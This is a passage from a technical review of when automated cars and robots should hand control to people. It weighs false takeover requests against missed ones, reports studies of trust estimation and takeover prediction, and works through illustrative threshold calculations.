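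Differences in method may explain some of the disagreement. Controllers who act before an alert can't show a delayed response to it, so the air traffic data might not show a cry-wolf effect even if there is one. The hospital data could exaggerate the effect because they don't separate it from the effect of the number of alerts.

Hospitals could run a cleaner test by changing the alarm settings for some patients and timing the nurses' responses. Paine and colleagues reviewed eight studies that tried to reduce alarms, but most of these changed several things at once and judged success by the number of alarms. In the one randomised trial of a lower alarm limit for blood oxygen, setting the limit at 85% instead of 90% cut alarms by 61% but led to significantly more episodes of genuinely low oxygen.

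## How false requests limit the sensitivity of switching schemes

Designers of takeover systems, like the hospitals that tried a lower oxygen-alarm limit, have to balance needless requests against failures to alert people when they are needed. If needless requests make people less likely to respond, increasing sensitivity eventually does more harm than good. The point at which this happens depends on how a system decides to switch and how people react when the decision is wrong.

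### How schemes decide to switch

A trust-triggered scheme changes who is in control when the operator's estimated trust crosses a set level. In its simplest form, the rule is to hand control to the person when

T̂ < θ

Here T̂ is the estimated trust and θ is the level the designers chose. Someone who distrusts a robot will probably interrupt it anyway, so an orderly handover seems better.

*Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop* (2018) describes a scheme that switches between manual and automatic planning of a robot team's movements, based on the operator's trust in the robots. Software computes this trust while the robots work. The robots carry out the movements themselves in both modes. The scheme is a compromise between safety and efficiency, because human planning helps in some circumstances but is hard to verify.

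Other schemes replace the single cut-off with several levels of autonomy, chosen according to estimated trust and the state of the task. In *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling* (Li and Zhang, 2023), a robot infers trust from the timing of events in its communication with the team and adjusts how much it does alone. It is also designed to build and repair trust. In a search-and-rescue experiment, it performed the task better than a version that made no attempt to preserve trust, and people found it more acceptable.

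Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, used the robot's progress as the trigger instead. An operator could drive the robot with a joypad or let it navigate by itself, and a software switcher could also change the mode. The switcher compared the robot's speed towards its goal with the speed that an ideal planner would choose:

e(t) = ideal speed − actual speed

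It then smoothed this error, so that a brief slowdown wouldn't count as a failure:

E(t) = α × e(t) + (1 − α) × E(t − 1)

The switcher changed the mode whenever E rose above 0.07 metres per second, no matter who was in control. With α at 0.06, each new reading had a weight of only 6% in E. If the robot stopped and the error stayed at its maximum of 0.1 metres per second, E would reach only 0.027 metres per second after five readings and would cross the threshold after 20.

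The researchers chose α and the threshold by replaying earlier trials in which only the operators could switch modes. They looked for the values that best matched the operators' switches, with a fixed penalty for every switch that no operator had made. In a pilot test, the switcher still changed modes so often that the researchers replaced it. One possible reason is that the replays penalized needless switches but left out operators' reactions to them, which change what the robot does next in real use.

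In August 2026, *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) set out a theory of when it is worthwhile for a person to override a machine. The rule depends on p, the probability that the person will override it, and on the costs of switching. An override is worthwhile only if p exceeds a threshold p*. When the human's switching cost (h) equals the machine's (a), the threshold is 0.5. It is low when h is much smaller than a, and high when h is much larger. A formula with these properties is:

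p* = h / (h + a)

If taking control cost the person three times as much as it cost the machine, the threshold would be 0.75.

A related paper, *Flip-Team* (2026), adds the condition that the benefit of passing control to the person must exceed h / p, where h is the switching cost and p is the probability that the person responds. With a switching cost of 2 units and p at 0.5, the benefit must be more than 4 units. If p fell to 0.25, it would have to be more than 8. A cry-wolf effect could enter the theory through p, since a switch is harder to justify when people respond less often. However, the paper's numerical example keeps p constant over time.

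### How often estimated trust is wrong

A trust-triggered scheme depends on how accurately it estimates trust. Ayoub and colleagues estimated drivers' trust from skin conductance, heart rate and eye movements, and the best of their five machine-learning models reached an F1 score of 89.1%. F1 combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of real cases that it detects. A score of 89.1% could mean 89.1% on both, or 99% on one and 81% on the other. Designers need both figures, because false detections of distrust cause unnecessary handovers and missed detections leave real distrust unaddressed.

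Even an estimate that is right 89% of the time would cause many needless handovers. Suppose a car checks the driver's trust every 25 seconds, as often as drivers rated it in Ayoub and colleagues' study, and trust is actually low in 10% of the checks. If the estimate is right 89% of the time for both high and low trust, it will indicate low trust about 27 times an hour, and about 14 of those results will be wrong. Errors would probably cluster, so the driver might experience fewer but longer episodes.

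Estimates may also be much worse for people whose data the model wasn't trained on. In *Human-Centered Non-Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals* (2026), models built for one driver were 92.68% accurate, while models trained on several drivers were 54% accurate. The experiment had four drivers and dealt with awareness rather than trust. But if the same is true of trust, a car's estimates would be least accurate in its first weeks with a new owner, when the owner is also forming an opinion of its requests.

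Trust also changes differently from person to person. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) fitted models to 51 people who supervised a robot. About 59% fell into an "ambivalent" group, 33% into a "pessimistic" one and 8% into an "optimistic" one. A switching scheme with a single threshold could therefore give supervisors control at different moments even if they had watched the same performance.

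Even a perfect estimate of the driver's trust would be a poor guide to whether the situation needs a person. If a nervous driver distrusts the car on an empty road, a handover would respect the driver's feelings but would be unnecessary for safety. A driver reading a novel may trust the car completely just before it needs help.

### How well software predicts takeovers

Confidence-triggered switching avoids that problem because it depends on the machine's estimate of its own competence. Results from ordinary driving suggest that these estimates are still poor.

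In *BATON*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 205 hours of everyday driving by 173 people in cars with Level 2 assistance, and tested how well software could predict when drivers would take over. With one false alarm per hour, the best model detected 28% of takeovers, largely from signals that the driver had already begun to brake or steer. When the researchers removed those signals and required a prediction at least a second before the driver acted, the models detected at most 2%.

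Openpilot, a driver-assistance program, predicts its own disengagements while it drives. Wang and colleagues scored these predictions on a scale where random guessing would get 0.12 and perfect prediction 1. Openpilot scored 0.29, and the researchers' own model scored 0.77 on the same data. The comparison used only five test routes, so the exact gap is uncertain.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, tested one detector at three thresholds. When a car was closing in on the vehicle ahead, the detector predicted whether the driver would switch the assistance off.

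| False-alarm rate | Takeovers detected | Detected at least 1 second early |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 33.1% | 19.8% |
| 5.3% | 48.0% | 29.2% |
| 11.6% | 57.8% | 38.3% |

These rates correspond to a d′ between 1.4 and 1.6, compared with 3.3 for the detector in the earlier motorway example. Even at the most sensitive setting, the detector missed more than 40% of takeovers.

Both studies predicted what drivers would do, not when the car would fail. Drivers sometimes take over because they dislike how the car is driving, and failing to predict those takeovers isn't dangerous. The results may therefore underestimate how well a car could predict its own failures, but they give little reason to expect a d′ of 3.3.

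### Hit rate times compliance

A request protects the driver only if the car issues it and the driver acts on it in time. The share of dangerous situations in which both happen is:

protection = hit rate × compliance

Compliance here means the share of *true* requests that the driver answers in time. A driver who glances up at every request but takes over only when necessary could not take over for most requests and still have a compliance of nearly 1.

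At its low threshold, the detector in the motorway example has a hit rate of 0.95, and 9% of its requests are true. At its high threshold, the hit rate is 0.73, and half of the requests are true. Suppose compliance is 0.60 at the low threshold, because so many requests are false, and 0.95 at the high threshold. These compliance figures are illustrative, and no experiment has measured them.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
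|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Compliance (illustrative) | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Protection | 0.57 | 0.69 |

The less sensitive setting, which has the high threshold, protects the driver in 69 of every 100 dangerous situations, and the more sensitive one, which has the low threshold, in only 57. The low threshold would protect the driver more often if compliance with its requests were above about 0.73, since 0.95 × 0.73 is also 0.69. It is therefore better as long as false requests don't reduce compliance below 77% of its level at the high threshold.

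The best threshold therefore depends on the size of the cry-wolf effect. If drivers complied with 96% of requests at both thresholds, the overall rate in Taylor and colleagues' experiment, the low threshold would protect them in 91% of cases and the high one in 70%. The high threshold would be much better if drivers behaved like the many students in the simulated chemical plant who ignored nearly all alarms, but those students had far less at stake than drivers do.

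If the cry-wolf effect only delays drivers, its importance depends on how much notice they get. A one-second delay reduces protection only if it makes some drivers respond too late, which should happen less often with ten seconds' notice than with three.

Each further increase in sensitivity also brings a smaller benefit. With Wang and Zhou's detector, moving from the first threshold to the second would be worthwhile if compliance stayed at or above 69% of its level before the move. Moving from the second to the third would require compliance to stay at or above 83%.

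### Adding fallbacks and the cost of responding

The calculation so far treats an ignored request as no better than a miss. Under Regulation 157, however, a Level 3 car slows to a stop if the driver doesn't respond to a request, whereas after a miss it drives on. With the illustrative figures, the low threshold is again the safer one if stopping prevents harm in more than about 36% of the cases where the driver ignores a true request.

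If drivers ignored 40% of requests at the low threshold, this fallback would cause about 400 needless stops per 20,000 cases, compared with about four at the high threshold. Each stop could itself cause a crash on a busy motorway.

Needless takeovers also do harm, and counting that harm favours the high threshold. If, as before, each takeover does 1 unit of harm and each unanswered danger does 50, and the stopping manoeuvre is left aside, the low threshold does about 2,800 units of harm per 20,000 cases and the high one about 1,670. The low threshold would then need a compliance of 0.91, rather than 0.73, to do no more harm than the high one.

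A threshold between these two can do better than either. With full compliance and these costs, the best setting has a hit rate of about 0.89, and 19% of its requests are true. Its cost is lower than the high threshold's at 0.95 compliance as long as its own compliance is at least 0.84. A designer who isn't sure how drivers will react could reasonably start with this setting.

### Lessons from weather warnings

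Meteorologists have studied the same problem for public warnings. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) applied the cost rule from the motorway example to the probability of bad weather. They then assumed that people comply less when a forecaster warns them on weaker evidence.

In the simplest version, compliance equals the warning threshold. A forecaster who gives a warning at a 20% chance gets 20% compliance, and one who waits for 90% gets 90%. If every forecast probability is equally common, the share of bad-weather events that come with a warning is 1 minus the square of the threshold. Protection is then:

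threshold × (1 − threshold²)

This is again compliance times hit rate, and it is highest at a threshold of about 58%. If the cost of acting is 2% of the loss, as in the motorway example, the best threshold is still about 58%, although the usual cost rule would set it at 2%. Roulston and Smith point out that the UK Met Office used a 60% threshold for its early warnings of severe weather, which would be hard to justify if everyone complied.

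The cry-wolf effect still has a large influence in a milder version, where compliance is about 40% when the threshold is 1% and 79% when it is 30%. If acting costs 1% of the loss, the best threshold is about 30%, and using it instead of 1% cuts average costs by more than half. This result requires confident forecasts to be fairly common. When they are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, the best threshold saves less than 5%, because people ignore most warnings whatever the forecaster does.

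Carmakers can't take a threshold directly from the model, because Roulston and Smith chose its compliance curves for illustration and describe the true relationship as poorly understood. Dangerous situations on the road are also rare, so a carmaker might gain less from a high threshold than the simplest version of the model implies.

Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2021), in *Socio-meteorology*, simulated 1,000 years of flood warnings in which trust changed over time. In the basic version, trust rose by 0.1 after a correct warning and fell by 0.1 after a false alarm or a missed flood. Even when responding to a false alarm cost nothing, the best policy limited false alarms, because each one left people less prepared for the next flood. Sawada et al. call this effect an "implicit cost".

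Trust had more influence on the best threshold where floods were rare, partly because there were few chances to regain it. Takeover requests may be similar, since drivers might go months between true ones. A higher threshold was best when false alarms reduced trust much more than missed floods did. In the driving experiments, misses reduced trust more than false alarms did, which would favour a lower threshold.

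The size of the cry-wolf effect is as uncertain for weather warnings as for cars. Sawada and colleagues cite a study in which tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. They also cite an experiment on road-icing forecasts in which false alarms hardly affected compliance.

*The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (2019) uses game theory to study when employees will obey an order to evacuate. In its example, employees comply fully only if the threat detector is accurate enough to make the authority sufficiently confident that a threat is real.

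### Can low trust feed on itself?

A trust-triggered scheme could get stuck in a loop. If the robot hands back a task needlessly, the operator trusts it less, and the lower estimate of trust triggers another handback. The robot then does less of the work, so it has fewer chances to regain trust. This loop is an inference from how the rule works, and no experiment appears to have observed it.

In the trust model that Mangalindan and Srivastava fitted to their shelf-robot data, repeated requests in easy scenes pull trust towards 3.25 out of 10. Suppose a robot makes a request whenever trust is below 5. If trust dropped just below 5 during a series of easy scenes, the first request would lower it to about 4.86 and the second to 4.73. Trust would keep falling towards 3.25, so the robot would keep making requests for as long as the easy scenes continued.

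The loop would end if the robot tried the next easy task alone and succeeded, which would raise trust from 4.86 to about 5.23. In hard scenes, requests pull trust towards 6.5, so the same rule would correct itself. The real robot's policy was never to make requests in easy scenes, and the model is based on few such requests, so the example shows that a loop is possible but not that it is likely.

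The evidence for the first step of the loop is weak. False requests hardly changed trust ratings in Ayoub and colleagues' experiment. However, Mangalindan and Srivastava found that trust fell when supervisors interrupted the robot, so refusing to hand over to a doubtful supervisor could damage trust more than a needless request would.

People and switching software have taken control from each other, though trust wasn't the trigger. After the failed pilot test, Chiou and colleagues built a more cautious switcher that didn't intervene while the robot was reversing, since the operator was probably trying to free it. It worked well in a simulation. They then had 12 people drive a real robot through offices and a corridor to look for victims and hazard signs. Some operators left the planned route to read a sign more closely, or struggled to get past a box in a doorway. The switcher classified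 this as poor performance and gave control to the robot, and the operators took it back.

Control changed hands an average of 15.1 times per trial when the switcher could intervene, and 9.1 times when only the operator could. The switcher made only 3.4 of those 15.1 changes. Trials in which it intervened more often also took longer, although it may have intervened more because operators were struggling. Many participants said that they generally trusted the switcher but sometimes found it intrusive, so operators can evidently struggle with a switcher for control without losing trust in it.

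The 2026 authority-switching theory could produce a different loop. One of its guidelines is to alert the person, or make switching easier, when they seem unlikely to override the machine. If the person stopped responding because of too many needless alerts, more alerts would be the wrong remedy, so the designer would first need to know why the person was unlikely to override.

### Separate thresholds and minimum intervals

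A thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 doesn't keep switching when the temperature hovers around 20. A trust-triggered scheme could likewise hand over control when trust falls below 4 and take it back only when trust rises above 6.

Xu and Sankar (2026), in *Gating Before Commitment*, tested separate thresholds for starting and stopping warnings in software that checks an automated car's planned manoeuvres. A warning started when a conflict score reached 0.35 and stopped only when the score fell below 0.25. In ordinary city driving, the redesigned software produced 0.34 false warnings per minute, down from 1.54 with the earlier version.

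The earlier version had counted uncertainty as half a conflict, and the redesign treated it as no evidence either way. That change alone, without the second threshold, brought the rate down to 0.34. The separate thresholds mainly kept warnings on for longer once they had started. This can prevent flickering but not the first false request, which may do the most harm. The test also had no human operator, so it can't show how either change affects compliance.

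Separate thresholds could make a trust loop worse, because trust would have to climb further before the scheme returned control to the robot. Operators already seem to behave this way when they do the switching themselves. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021) reports an experiment in which operators could switch a robot's autonomy on and off. They took longer to switch autonomy back on after an unreliable robot had improved than they had taken to switch it off. A trust-triggered scheme might therefore need to give the robot some easy, low-risk work while trust is still low.

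A minimum interval between switches can also prevent rapid changes. Chiou and colleagues' switcher could not switch again for a couple of seconds after each change. This didn't stop the conflict, which seemed to develop over a longer period. A longer interval might have helped the operators, but in a car it could block a necessary request.

That risk is greatest if failures come in clusters. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, studied records of AI agents that write software or do other multi-step tasks. Including earlier errors improved their models' predictions of new ones. If cars behave similarly, a fixed interval would suppress requests when they are most likely to be true.

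Clustering would be a reason to vary the threshold instead. Suppose that after one real problem, the share of cases that need the driver rises from 1 in 200 to 1 in 20 for a while. At the low threshold, the share of true requests would rise from 9% to 50%, with the same detector and hit rate. The car could therefore use the low threshold for the next few minutes and a higher one on an uneventful drive.

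### A price on each request

Designers can also penalize the system for every handover. Yan and colleagues did this to discourage repeated handovers in a model that decides when a person should take over from an AI agent and when the agent should resume. In simulations, the learned policy did better than leaving either the person or the agent in charge throughout. But Yan and colleagues assume that the person is reliable, so in their model a needless handover adds a penalty without making the person less responsive to the next one.

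If the harm assigned to a false request included the cry-wolf effect, it would depend on the measured size of that effect. With the same values of 1 and 50 units, if each false request lowered compliance with the next true one by 1 percentage point, it would add an expected 0.5 units of future harm, for a total of 1.5 units. With a drop of 5 points, the total would be 3.5 units, most of it from the effect on the driver.

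At the low threshold, there are about ten false requests for every true one. If each false request lowered compliance by even 1 point and these effects added up, compliance would be about 10 points lower by the time a true request arrived. An effect too small for most of the driving experiments to detect could therefore matter, though the total would be smaller if drivers forgot false requests quickly.

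### Better detectors

The better detector in the motorway example, with a d′ of about 4.2, has a hit rate of 0.95, and half of its requests are true. If compliance were again 0.95, it would protect the driver in 90% of dangerous situations, compared with 69% for the original detector at its high threshold.

Designers would still have to consider how drivers react. In Sawada and colleagues' simulations, the best threshold depended more on how trust responded to errors when forecasts were more accurate. With a poor forecast, the threshold has to stay in the narrow range where the forecast works. A better forecast works over a wider range, so designers can adjust the threshold to suit drivers.

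An improvement may also disappear in unfamiliar conditions. False warnings from Xu and Sankar's software rose to 7.5 per minute on motorway recordings from outside the setting it was calibrated for. Most of these recordings lacked the yellow centre line that the software used to find its lane. A car with one fixed threshold could therefore issue requests that are reliable on one road and almost useless on the next, and its driver might come to distrust them on both.
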